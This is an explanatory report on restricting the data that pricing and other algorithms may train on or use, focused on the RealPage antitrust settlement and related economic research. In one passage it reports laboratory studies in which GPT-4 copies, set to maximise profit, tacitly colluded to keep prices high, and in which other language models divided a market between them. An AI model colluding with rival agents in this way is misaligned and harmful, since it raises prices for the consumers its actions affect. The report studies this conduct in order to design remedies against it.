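# Restricting an AI system's inputs and training data as a legal remedy

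## How data enters an algorithm and what an order can forbid

An input restriction is a binding rule that limits which data a company may use to train an algorithm, or which data the algorithm may use when it runs. Courts and regulators impose these restrictions when they conclude that an algorithm does harm because of the data it relies on. Competition authorities have used them against software that sets prices with rivals' confidential data, and privacy regulators have used them against companies that built products from personal data they had no right to use. In discrimination cases, the forbidden data is usually a trait such as race or sex.

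In this report, an algorithm is any procedure that turns data into an answer, a price or a decision. A model is an algorithm whose internal numbers a computer has calculated from past examples. Those numbers cause most of the legal difficulty, and even a very small model shows why.

### From a lease record to a recommended rent

Take an invented software company that advises landlords. It collects confidential lease records from three competing buildings of 100 flats each, and notes how many flats stand empty and what a standard flat rents for. The building with 2 empty flats gets $2,100 a month, the one with 4 gets $2,000, and the one with 6 gets $1,900. The company puts the records in one table and has a computer look for the rule that fits them best. A straight line fits exactly:

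rent = 2,200 − 50 × (number of empty flats)

Searching for that line is called training. The three records are the training data, and 2,200 and −50 are the model's weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, but *The Deletion Remedy*, by the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), describes their training in much the same way, with the computer repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors.

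A fourth landlord then signs up, with 3 empty flats, for which the line gives a rent of $2,050. The software looks up what rival buildings are charging new tenants this week, finds an average of $2,150, and recommends the midpoint, $2,100. The 3 and the $2,150 are runtime inputs, the data that a finished model or the software around it receives to produce a particular answer.

Suppose a regulator orders the company to delete the three lease records, and the company fully complies. The recommendation is still $2,100, because the formula doesn't refer back to the records. Deleting them has no effect until the company next retrains. Suppose the regulator instead bars the weekly lookup. The recommendation falls to $2,050, but the fourth landlord is still pricing by a line that came from competitors' leases. To remove that line, the company has to retrain. If it retrains on the landlord's own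 past leases, which show $2,000 with 2 flats empty and $1,940 with 4, the new line is 2,060 − 30 × (empty flats), and the recommendation for 3 empty flats is $1,970.

| The order | Source of the weights | Rivals' current rents at runtime | Recommended rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | Rivals' leases | Yes | $2,100 |
| Delete the lease records | Rivals' leases | Yes | $2,100 |
| Bar the weekly lookup | Rivals' leases | No | $2,050 |
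| Retrain on the landlord's own leases | Own leases | Yes | $2,060 |
| Retrain and bar the lookup | Own leases | No | $1,970 |

The figures are chosen to come out neatly, and a real model might recommend a higher rent after retraining, or the same one. But in real systems too, training and runtime are separate channels, and closing one leaves the other open. Large models also sometimes reproduce passages of their training data nearly word for word, as Wilf-Townsend notes, so a company can delete a file and still hold part of its contents inside the model.

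The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) in its antitrust case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, sets different rules for model training and runtime operation. It defines training as any process of analysing data to create or adjust a model, and runtime operation as whatever the product does while it runs.

### Where an order can act

The first step an order can forbid is *collecting* the data. The EDPB (2024), the board on which the European Union's national data protection authorities sit, lists safeguards that regulators may take into account when a company gathers text from the web, such as leaving out certain categories of data, skipping sites that object to scraping, and setting limits by date. An order could impose the same measures. A ban on collection is the most thorough restriction for the future, but it doesn't affect data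 the company already holds.

An order can also let the company hold the data but forbid combining it. The rent company could then keep each landlord's records in a separate store and serve each landlord from that store alone. This matters in competition cases because a landlord can use its own figures without harm, and the problem begins when they are combined with rivals' figures.

An order can also forbid *training* on the data and *using it at runtime*, and the example has shown why each needs its own clause. Finally, an order can forbid the company to *keep* the data or the models it made from the data. Model deletion, an order to destroy the models, is the harshest of these measures and sometimes the only one that has any effect on an unlawfully trained model.

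Orders usually combine several of these restrictions, because a company that is barred from training on certain data but allowed to keep it still has the means to break the rule.

### The legal instruments

Much depends on which legal instrument carries the restriction, because that settles who reviews it, who can enforce it and whom it binds.

The usual instrument in American antitrust cases is the *consent decree*, a settlement that a court enters as an enforceable judgment, generally without an admission of wrongdoing. The court keeps jurisdiction and can punish a breach as contempt. A federal judge approved RealPage's consent decree in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

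Before a judge may enter such a decree, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires the Justice Department to publish the proposed decree with a statement explaining it and the alternatives considered, and to take public comments for 60 days. The judge then decides whether the decree is in the public interest, considering factors such as its effect on competition, its enforcement provisions and whether its terms are ambiguous. Congress passed the act after a scandal over the Nixon administration's settlement with the conglomerate ITT.

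This review is limited, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) shows. It approved the government's settlement over Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of its competitor Juniper Networks, even though the judge found that the companies had failed to disclose some of their lobbying contacts and the government had failed to list remedies it had considered. He reasoned that a settlement need not deliver everything the government sued for, because the alternative may be no relief at all, and that the only test is whether it falls "within the reaches of the public interest." Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) wondered whether the Act still has any practical effect. That may overstate the problem, but this kind of review is unlikely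 to catch a badly chosen list of forbidden data, because a judge can reject a rule for being unclear but mostly leaves it to the government to decide whether a different rule would have worked better.

The *Federal Trade Commission*, which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law, can issue an order itself, as it did in 2021 against the photo storage company Everalbum. Alternatively, the government can take an agreed order to a federal court, as it did in 2022 against the maker of the children's weight-loss app Kurbo. Model deletion became a remedy for misuse of data in 2019. For decades before that, Wilf-Townsend writes, the remedies were a fine, destruction of the data, and enforceable promises about future practice.

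*Private settlements* of antitrust suits can also restrict data, though most are about money. Anyone injured by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss, and a government decree neither helps nor hinders such a suit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) in the RealPage case. A settlement binds only those who sign it. This is also true for public authorities. North Carolina's own case against RealPage was still going after the federal judgment, as WSOC-TV confirmed with the state's attorney general.

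In Europe, a competition case can end in *commitments*, which are promises the company offers. The European Commission asks competitors and customers whether the promises would work, the company improves them, and a formal decision makes them binding. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the decision to make binding commitments* describes these steps for Amazon, which promised to stop using the non-public data of independent sellers to benefit its own retail business. An *undertaking*, a term common in Britain and Ireland, is a similar promise to a regulator or a court.

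European privacy law adds the *processing ban*. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities can restrict what a company does with personal data, either temporarily or, according to the law firm William Fry, permanently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists further measures, including a fine, erasing the unlawful part of a dataset and, where nothing narrower is possible, erasing the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and the authority may consider factors such as the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data involved and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

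The same opinion separates training from runtime, which limits the effect of unlawful training on a model's later use. If a bank unlawfully trains a lending model on its customers' files, but the finished weights reveal nothing about any identifiable person, then in the EDPB's view the bank should still be able to run the model on new applicants, as long as it handles the applicants' data lawfully. The regulator can still act against the original training, and the bank must do more than assert that the model is anonymous.

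### Inputs, outputs, structure and money

An input restriction is a *conduct remedy*, which governs how a company behaves. A *structural remedy* changes what the company owns, typically by requiring it to sell a business. A *monetary remedy* requires it to pay a fine to the state or damages to those it harmed.

Competition authorities have long been wary of conduct remedies, at least in merger cases. In its 2004 guide, the US Justice Department called structural remedies "relatively clean and certain" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Justice Department Revises Merger Remedies Guidelines*, 2020). The department still strongly preferred them in its 2020 manual because, according to Morrison Foerster (2020), it did not want to police conduct. It withdrew that manual in 2022, but the European Commission remains wary of conduct remedies and cleared no merger on them alone in 2025, according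 to Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report*.

The preference doesn't suit harmful algorithms well. If the rent company sold its software, the new owner would have the same line and the same weekly lookup. A sale can also be less substantial than it sounds. The business that Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to sell had about 0.1 percent of the relevant market, according to an expert for the states that opposed the deal, who relied on estimates by the federal government's own expert.

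A fine can be very large, but it leaves the algorithm running. European antitrust fines since 2004 total over €42 billion, according to the EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). When the Federal Trade Commission fined Google in 2019 for harvesting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, partly because the penalty would not reverse the value that the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm. Remedies can be combined. The landlord Greystar, a defendant in the RealPage litigation, accepted conduct terms from the federal government and separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported.

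The closest alternative to an input restriction is a rule on *outputs*, which is also a conduct remedy. Such a rule might cap the rents a program recommends, or the gap between the rates at which a lender approves two groups of applicants. It addresses the harm directly, but it requires someone in government to decide what rent or gap is acceptable. Hewlett Packard Enterprise at one point offered not to raise prices faster than inflation for a year, and to pay a $70 million penalty if it did. The Justice Department left the offer out of the final deal, and one of the company's negotiators assumed that the department did not want to set a precedent.

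An input restriction avoids that awkwardness because the authority never has to name a price. It specifies whose data the algorithm may use and lets the landlord decide the rest. Inputs also seem possible to list and inspect, since a database has named columns and an inspector can in principle go through them and the code that reads them. This seems much more concrete than asking whether thousands of rents are "competitive".

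The rent company illustrates two reasons to doubt that this remedy is as good as it looks. The first is that the restriction may not remove the harm. Barring the lookup lowered the recommendation by $50 but left the rivals' line in place. Even after retraining, the software might use advertised rents, which are public and closely follow the confidential ones, to recover much of the information it lost. A permitted variable that carries much of the information in a forbidden one is called a proxy.

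It is also doubtful that anyone can tell whether the company obeyed. Suppose it announces that it has retrained on lawful data and shows the inspector its weights, 2,200 and −50. The three confidential leases produced those weights, but so would two different leases, one at $2,150 with 1 flat empty and one at $1,950 with 5. The inspector cannot tell from the weights alone which set of leases the company used.

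## Deciding whether restricting data would cure the harm

Before anyone restricts data, they have to determine whether the harm depends on it. The test is to imagine removing the data while keeping everything else the same, including the software, customers and owners. A restriction can cure the harm if the price would then fall to roughly the competitive level. If the price would stay the same, the restriction would burden the company without benefiting the public.

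For the invented rent company the test gives a partial answer. Taking rivals' data out of both training and runtime lowered the recommended rent from $2,100 to $1,970, so $130 of it depended on the data. It doesn't follow that $1,970 is a competitive rent. Writing P for the price the software recommends:

P(all data) − P(permitted data) = what the restriction removes

P(permitted data) − P(under competition) = what it leaves behind

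An authority usually starts out knowing only P(all data).

Pricing software is a good test case because it can raise prices in three different ways. Competitors can pool their confidential data, or they can adopt a shared pricing rule that increases their combined profit. Or each can run its own program, which learns from experience not to undercut the others because doing so is unprofitable.

### Two sellers, three routes

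Two kiosks sell similar sandwiches to 100 customers a day, and each sandwich costs $1 to make. Each kiosk has a weight, e^(4 × (2 − price)), which shrinks as its price rises. Its share of the customers is its weight divided by the sum of both weights plus 1, where the 1 represents the option of going without lunch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses the same formula and settings, which come from earlier simulations of pricing programs.

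| Prices | Sandwiches sold | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 each | $34 each |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | A 62, B 22 | A $41, B $20 |

At $1.47 neither kiosk can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest at $1.92, but each can gain at first by undercutting the other. If kiosk A cuts its price to $1.66, it earns $41 that day instead of $34. If B then drops to $1.47 and stays there, A has gained $7 once and loses $12 on every later day. High prices last only if B notices A's cut and responds by cutting its own price.

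Suppose the kiosks sell mostly through private discounts to nearby offices, so neither can see what the other charges. When B sells 22 sandwiches instead of 37, it can't tell whether A has cut its price or the offices are quiet. Discounting is then fairly safe, so both kiosks do it and the price drifts towards $1.47. If both kiosks send their receipts to a software company that reports back every evening, each learns of the other's discounts the same day. Discounting is no longer profitable, and the price can stay at $1.92. Input restrictions suit this case because a ban on pooling the receipts would restore the uncertainty and lower the price.

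With a *shared rule*, both kiosks use the same software, which looks for the price that earns its clients the most in total and recommends $1.92 to both. Rivals' receipts make that price easier to find, but once the vendor has found it, a programmer can write "cost plus 92 cents" into the code. A ban on confidential data then leaves the price at $1.92.

*Self-taught programs* need even less data. Each kiosk runs software from a different vendor and posts its prices on a board outside. Each program tries various prices, but rivals match any cut, and it settles somewhere near $1.92. The programs use no confidential data that an order could ban. An order could bar them from using rivals' posted prices, but that would also prevent them from undercutting a rival that lowered its price.

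Real cases mix these routes. *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026), by the lawyers Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, says the government's complaint against RealPage centred on landlords knowingly using the same algorithm. That is closest to a shared rule, but the settlement relies heavily on limiting rivals' data. Whether the settlement will work depends on how the software raised rents, if it did.

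### What happened to American rents

The most thorough evidence comes from Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which property managers had adopted pricing software and when. They matched this to yearly rents and occupancy in about 37,000 apartment buildings across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings used such software. Nearly all of those used either RealPage's YieldStar or a competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017 and continued to run separately.

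Calder-Wang and Kim first compared users of the software with non-users of similar quality in the same city. In 2009, at the bottom of the recession, users' rents were 3.8 percent lower. In 2015, during the recovery, they were 2.7 percent higher. The 2009 figure supports the industry's defence that the software helps landlords cut rents sooner when they might otherwise keep last year's rent and leave flats empty. The 2015 figure proves little, because either quick reactions or coordination would produce it. In their conference slides, Calder-Wang and Kim also suggest that the software may help landlords make full use of market power they already have. That would be bad for tenants, but having such power isn't in itself illegal.

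To test whether landlords were only reacting quickly or were pricing together, they compared users of the software across neighbourhoods. If landlords were only reacting quickly, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt the same program. Instead, going from almost no neighbouring buildings on YieldStar to all of them was associated with rents about 4 percent higher and occupancy 4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were about 7 percent and 5.6 points. The share of neighbours on the other program made no clear difference. This looks like landlords on the same software pricing together, though higher costs in those neighbourhoods could create the same pattern.

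Last, they modeled renters' choices in ten cities to estimate how many tenants a building loses when it raises its rent and where those tenants go. They then calculated the markup a landlord would choose if it counted only its own profits, and the higher markup it would choose if it also counted the profits of other landlords using the same program. For both programs, actual rents between 2009 and 2017 fit the joint calculation better. They found no significant evidence that users of one program coordinated with users of the other.

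The difference in markup came to about $25 per flat per month in 2019, or 1.4 percent of the average rent. Over the 4.2 million flats that used the software, that is roughly $105 million a month. The $25 figure is safer than the $53 per flat that the slides lead with, because the $53 depends on the assumption that RealPage coordinated the customers of both programs after the merger. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish full coordination from competition.

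Like the estimate in the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), this estimate covers only the effect of coordination. It leaves out what tenants save when software cuts rents sooner, so it still doesn't measure the net effect on tenants. Calder-Wang and Kim combined the two effects for Seattle and found that, on balance, the software lowered rents in the buildings that used it in 2009 and raised them in 2019, when far more buildings had it.

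None of this settles the choice of remedy, because the two economists had no access to the algorithms and say they can't explain how joint pricing came about. Someone may have written it into the code, or it could have come from a statistical mistake. If software tests higher rents in many competing buildings at once, few tenants have anywhere cheaper to go, so the program greatly underestimates how sensitive they are to price.

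A ban on using competitors' non-public data might well remove only part of the $25. The Justice Department's complaint said that LRO did not need the same type and quantity of this data as YieldStar. Yet LRO's users also seem to have priced jointly, and the neighbourhood effect was at least as large for them. If pooled data were the whole explanation, LRO's users should have looked more competitive than they did. However, LRO may have used some confidential data, and the estimates are too rough to rank the two programs.

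Prices can also move together without a common vendor. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that each predict what a customer will pay. Customers are always worse off when the firms' predictions are more alike, and a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate model because it is closer to its rival's. Sharing training data is one way to make predictions alike, so a ban on sharing would help, but it wouldn't stop the firms from choosing similar models.

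### Better information or collusion

Pooled data may raise rents without collusion, because a landlord who knows the market better will set different rents even when acting alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate the effects of information and collusion by working backwards from observed prices. They calculate what a landlord's costs would have to be for its rents to be its best independent choice, allowing for a very wide range of things the landlord might have known. If no plausible costs fit, better information can't explain the rents, and the landlords must have had some way to punish price cuts. The January draft is preliminary, and its abstract describes the method but doesn't estimate how much of the rent increase came from information and how much from collusion.

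Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that pooling data helps tenants. In their account, a landlord who sees only its own empty flats sets a rent that is right on average. If it could also see its rivals' vacancies, it would raise the rent when rivals were full and cut it when they had empty flats. The rivals would do the same, and the average rent would fall. Limits on fresh, local data would therefore remove a source of competition.

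The article also offers a reason why the overcharge is so small. American apartments were 94.3 percent full in February 2026, and a nearly full building can't take in many of a neighbour's tenants. Neighbouring buildings are therefore already weak competitors and have little to gain from coordinating. Two of the article's four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

Their case for pooling assumes that each landlord uses the shared data for its own profit. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) assume the opposite, that a middleman knows demand better than its clients and tells them only what will maximise their joint profit. Such a cartel is at risk on busy days. If twice as many customers come to the kiosks, the gain from undercutting doubles from $7 to $14, while the later loss is still $12 a day. The middleman does best by telling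 clients the truth when demand is below some cutoff and, above it, saying only that demand is high and recommending one price to everyone.

Under this policy, prices fall readily in a slump and hardly move in a boom. So a well-run cartel could also have produced the rent cuts of 2009, which are the best evidence for the industry's defence. In earlier models, where the middleman told the firms everything, the results for consumers were mixed. In this one, better data hurts consumers whenever it would hurt them under a monopoly. The model leaves out landlords who don't use the software, a serious gap because three quarters of the buildings in the rent study didn't use it.

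It seems that the same occupancy figures can help or hurt tenants, depending on who decides how to use them. The case for barring pooled data is strongest when a single vendor controls both what competitors know about the market and what they charge.

### Programs that learn not to undercut

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated competing sellers that used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it with the profit it earns. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate. Fish and colleagues recount that the programs held prices above the competitive level after long enough training, and responded to a price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

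Critics replied that no business would train a program that long and that competitors could easily exploit it. Doane and colleagues add, citing other simulations, that coordination requires unusually similar programs and breaks down with modest differences in software or access to data. But they also cite some evidence from a real market. A study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that margins rose by about 28 percent where there were only two stations and both adopted pricing algorithms.

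Language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers in a market like the kiosks', in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. In every round, each copy received its own costs, sales and profits, both sellers' posted prices, and its notes from the round before. Each copy was told to maximise long-run profit. The copies couldn't communicate, and nothing in the instructions suggested that they cooperate or that the rival was a computer.

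Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. One version included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The other repeated that profit came first, and it led to clearly higher prices and profits close to the maximum. To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs to an early round and replaced one copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and that copy then charged substantially more. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. In a related experiment, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. These are laboratory results, but Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have already adopted generative AI for pricing.

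A ban on using rivals' confidential data would have done nothing here, because no such data was involved. Hiding the posted prices might have helped, although a seller whose sales suddenly drop from 37 to 22 can still guess that a rival has cut its price. An authority also could not restrict the training data in a targeted way, because nobody knows what in GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars, and tracing a model's behaviour to particular documents is still an unsolved problem.

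### When to choose an input restriction

An authority with the power to demand the software can do better than outside economists. It can rerun past recommendations with and without the rivals' data, ideally after retraining the model on what the order would permit. The comparison is imperfect, because companies and customers will adapt to the order, but it is a much better basis for a decision than a rise in rents. An input restriction is the right choice when these conditions hold:

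- Recommended prices fall substantially in the rerun. If they don't, the order should address the pricing rule, for example by requiring the vendor to maximise each client's profit separately, or by keeping close competitors off the same software.
- The company can't rebuild the lost information from proxies, such as advertised rents or, in lending, postcodes that stand in for race. If it can, the order has to cover the proxies as well or limit the outputs.
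- Competition can do without the data. If landlords need it to cut rents in a slump, a limit on its age or detail may preserve most of the benefit.
- The programs don't reach the same prices from public information. If they do, the authority can test them in a simulated market before companies use them. New York went further and banned algorithmic pricing in rental markets, a ban that RealPage is challenging on constitutional grounds.
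- An inspector can find out which data the software uses. Otherwise fines and damages may be the better choice, since a court can calculate an overcharge from prices alone.

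## Writing the restriction: the RealPage decree

The RealPage settlement is a useful model for drafting an input restriction. It sets separate rules for runtime and training, regulates the software's features, and defines almost every term it uses. It also has some gaps, most of which come from the definitions.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. RealPage sells three pricing programs. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar use applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from landlords' property management software. LRO uses figures that each landlord enters. The department alleged that landlords unlawfully agreed with RealPage to share confidential data and to align their pricing by using AIRM and YieldStar. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for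 such software, because no competitor could match its data without making similar agreements. RealPage's lawyer denied any wrongdoing, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

A ban on sharing data doesn't stop landlords from following a shared pricing rule, so a decree that addressed the whole complaint had to regulate how the software calculates prices as well as what data it uses.

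The parties filed the settlement on 24 November 2025. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May, though its summary calls the approval preliminary. The judgment was in place by 6 July, when the Justice Department (2026) referred to it as already entered, in papers for its settlement with another defendant, the property manager Willow Bridge. The judgment lasts seven years from entry, and the department can end it after four.

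Most of RealPage's duties began earlier. The company had 180 days to comply after the court entered the Justice Department's *Stipulation and Order*, a preliminary order that the parties filed with the settlement. If the court entered the order the day it was filed, the deadline was 23 May 2026.

### What counts as a rival's confidential data

The decree first defines "competitively sensitive information" as facts about a particular property that someone could reasonably use to work out its supply, demand or prices. This includes rents in signed leases, discounts, visits, applications, vacancies and lease end dates, as well as a landlord's pricing strategy and the settings it has chosen in its pricing software.

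Such information is nonpublic unless the general public can readily get it. An advertised rent is public, and so is a discount a leasing agent would offer any plausible prospective tenant. The rent in a signed lease is usually nonpublic. The definition therefore leaves RealPage free to use advertised rents as a proxy for the rents in signed leases.

Whether a building counts as a rival depends on who owns it. Two buildings with different owners are "unaffiliated" even if they share a manager, and the software must treat their data as it would if they had different managers. This matters because large managers run buildings for many owners.

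RealPage may keep collecting confidential data from its clients as long as it uses the data only as the decree allows. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, notes that these records update every night. So RealPage still receives information every day that it must keep out of its prices.

### Runtime and training

At runtime, when the software generates a price, the decree bars it from using other owners' nonpublic data of any age, with two exceptions for new buildings and old surveys. The hypothetical rent company would have to stop looking up each week what rivals charge new tenants, or take the figures from public listings instead.

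A companion clause bars RealPage from revealing one owner's confidential data to another through the software, even if the data is averaged or anonymized. Without this clause, RealPage could have excluded rivals' data from the calculation but still shown it to landlords in a chart.

The training rule is more of a compromise. RealPage may train on other owners' confidential data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. The U.S. Department of Justice bases the decree on the principle that firms should not use insight from competitors' confidential data to set prices. Strictly applied, that principle would rule out year-old data too, but the department thinks the data's age keeps the competitive risk small.

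Last year's rents are a poor guide to this week's, so limiting a model to older data probably does keep it from learning current rent levels. The limit is less likely to keep it from learning how tenants react to prices. If renters in a certain kind of building start to leave when the rent rises by 5 percent, the same was probably true a year ago, and a model can learn that almost as well from old records.

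The drafters dealt with part of this problem by limiting what the old data may teach. AIRM relies on three trained models:

- *AI Demand* predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat.
- *AI Supply I* predicts how likely a tenant is to renew before the landlord has approved a renewal offer.
- *AI Supply II* makes the same prediction once there is an approved offer, with a rent in it.

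RealPage may use rivals' confidential rents to train AI Supply II and for almost nothing else. The department made this exception because renewal offers are by nature nonpublic. RealPage may not use those rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its neighbours. The invented company would break this rule by fitting its line to rivals' rents, no matter how old the leases were.

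The limit covers only confidential rents, however. RealPage could apparently take year-old application counts from rivals' buildings, match them with the rents advertised for those buildings at the time, and train AI Demand on the result. The model would then learn how many applicants a building loses when its advertised rent rises. A drafter who wanted to prevent this would have to restrict combining the two kinds of data.

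The decree also bars a model trained on rivals' confidential data from distinguishing between places within the country, except that AIRM's three existing models may distinguish between states. The department considered states safe because they tend to be larger than the largest local rental markets in the complaint. But the District of Columbia, which the decree counts as a state, is smaller than its rental market, which extends well into Maryland and Virginia.

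Finally, RealPage has to retrain any model whose training data didn't comply with these rules. The decree doesn't require RealPage to destroy the earlier models or their training data.

### When an old lease is still running

The decree treats a lease as active while it is in effect, based on the end date the landlord has entered in the database. But if RealPage trains a model on a snapshot or backup of its database that is at least 16 months old when the model goes into use, none of the leases in that copy count as active.

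Suppose RealPage puts a new model into use on 1 June 2027 and has a copy of its database from 31 January 2026. The copy is 16 months old, so the proviso applies to it.

| Lease | Runs from and to | Running on 1 June 2027? | Usable without the proviso? | Usable from the old copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 Jan 2026 – 31 Dec 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 1 Sep 2026 – 28 Feb 2027 | No | No, less than 12 months old | Not in the copy |
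| 12 months | 1 Aug 2026 – 31 Jul 2027 | Yes | No | Not in the copy |
| 18 months | 1 Jan 2026 – 30 Jun 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 24 months | 1 Jan 2026 – 31 Dec 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |

RealPage can train on the 18-month lease because it also appears in the old copy, even though the lease has a month left and the tenant is still paying the rent in it. Judged by its end date alone, the lease would count as active and RealPage could not train on it. The same is true of the 24-month lease, which has seven months left.

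This probably does little harm. The U.S. Department of Justice cites federal statistics showing that 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7 percent of leases are longer. Many of those will also have ended after 16 months, and RealPage can use the rents from the rest only for AI Supply II. The proviso presumably saves the company from checking every lease in an old backup. Still, the database holds the end dates, so a drafter could have required RealPage to filter out the leases that were still in effect.

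Renewals may matter more, because the rule is based on the age of the agreement, and a tenant can keep paying the same rent after that agreement ends. Suppose a tenant signs a 12-month lease at $2,000 from January 2026 and renews at $2,000 a year later. By June 2027 the original lease is 17 months old and has expired, so the ordinary rule allows its use, even though it shows exactly what the tenant still pays. The same seems to be true of a tenant who stays on from month to month after the end date in the database.

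The decree also gives a reference date for only one of the two time limits. The 16 months run back from the day the model goes into use, but the 12 months could run back from either the start of training or the model's release. Those dates can be several months apart if the model takes that long to build and test. One line in the definitions could have specified which date applies.

### New buildings and old surveys

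RealPage's software normally needs two years of a building's records to estimate how demand responds to price. A new building has no records, so RealPage used to substitute *surrogate data*, meaning records from another building. Under the decree, RealPage must first look for a comparable building with the same owner. If there is none, it may use another owner's confidential data until the new building has two years of records, but only from outside the new building's metropolitan area. It also can't use the same borrowed data for two owners in one area. For example, if RealPage uses data from a Denver building for a new building in Dallas, it must use a different building's data for a competitor's new building in Dallas.

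RealPage can also create a demand curve without using confidential data or the building's own records. The decree calls this a *synthetic curve* and bars RealPage from using the same one for different owners' buildings in the same metropolitan area. Such a curve contains nothing secret, so the clause can only be meant to stop competitors from pricing by the same formula. But AIRM's clients also share AI Demand and the two supply models, and the decree doesn't require those to vary among clients.

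The clauses on *market surveys* cover an older way of gathering data, in which RealPage phoned and emailed landlords for occupancy figures and rents. Its software used the answers to estimate a building's position in its market. The company may no longer run such surveys, commission them or knowingly accept confidential data from them for use in pricing. The department still allowed limited use of survey data from before 30 September 2024, to avoid disrupting parts of the software it considered harmless. That data was more than a year and a half old when the court approved the settlement, so the exception should matter less each year.

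Leaving aside the exceptions for new buildings and old surveys, the rules for data about a competitor's building are as follows:

| Data about a competitor's building | To calculate a price | To train a model |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised rents and other public data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confidential data less than 12 months old, or from an active lease | Barred | Barred |
| Older confidential data other than rents | Barred | Allowed, within the geographic limits |
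| Older confidential rents | Barred | AI Supply II only |
| Data that a landlord types in about a competitor | Not barred for that landlord's own prices | Barred |

### Rules for the software itself

The complaint also described features that pushed rents up regardless of what data they used, and the decree has a separate set of rules for these features.

RealPage's software drew a price range from competitors' rents. Its recommendations could rise above the top of the range but could not fall below the bottom, which the complaint called a "soft ceiling" and a "hard floor". If the range is $1,900 to $2,200 and the software can recommend 5 percent more than the top ($2,310), the decree now requires RealPage to let the landlord choose settings that allow 5 percent less than the bottom ($1,805). A landlord who likes the hard floor may be able to keep it, because the decree only obliges RealPage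 to offer the choice.

The daily limit on price changes follows similar logic. The landlord must choose the percentage, which must be the same for increases and decreases. Previously, a program that let rents rise faster than they fell could push them up over time even if its forecasts were accurate.

For each type of flat, the software works out how many leases the landlord should aim to sign. If a building has ten flats to fill and the software sets a target of eight, it can recommend a higher rent and leave two empty. The decree also forbids lowering the target in this way, except to round it to a whole number. Once a building has reached its target, the software may still raise the recommended rent, but only using that building's own information.

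The decree also bars RealPage from making it harder to reject a recommendation, and from rewarding landlords or its own staff when landlords accept one. If the software accepts prices automatically, it must do so within limits each landlord has set. RealPage's pricing advisers may not pass on rivals' confidential data when they help a landlord set rents, and the company may not lead discussions of pricing strategy at its user meetings.

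The drafters apparently did not expect the data limits alone to restore competition, since they would then have needed few of these rules. A hard floor would keep rents up even if RealPage calculated it entirely from public listings.

### The American Antitrust Institute's objections

The American Antitrust Institute sent the department a detailed critique on 2 February 2026. The institute supported the settlement's aims but doubted that the text would achieve them. Some of its objections are stronger than others when compared with the settlement's clauses.

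Landlords can enter figures about their competitors by hand. Paragraph IV.A.3 explicitly bars this "Owner Inputted Data" from training, and the exception for data over 12 months old doesn't extend to it. The Institute argues that RealPage may use these figures both in training and at runtime, but it is wrong about training.

The Institute is right about runtime. The runtime ban in paragraph IV.A.1 covers "Unaffiliated Property Data", a term defined to exclude whatever landlords type in. Another clause bars RealPage from passing one landlord's entries to a different owner, but RealPage can still use them to price that landlord's own flats. If six neighbouring landlords ring each other every Monday and each types in the other five's vacancies, all six get prices based on pooled data. The Institute concedes that such calls might themselves break antitrust law, but it doubts that the department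 could police them in every local market.

This gap affects a whole product, because LRO runs on figures that landlords enter. The department acknowledges that those figures have included confidential information about competitors, and Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing among LRO's users too. The decree's text is therefore less strict than the department's explanation that runtime prices will rest solely on an owner's own confidential data and on public data.

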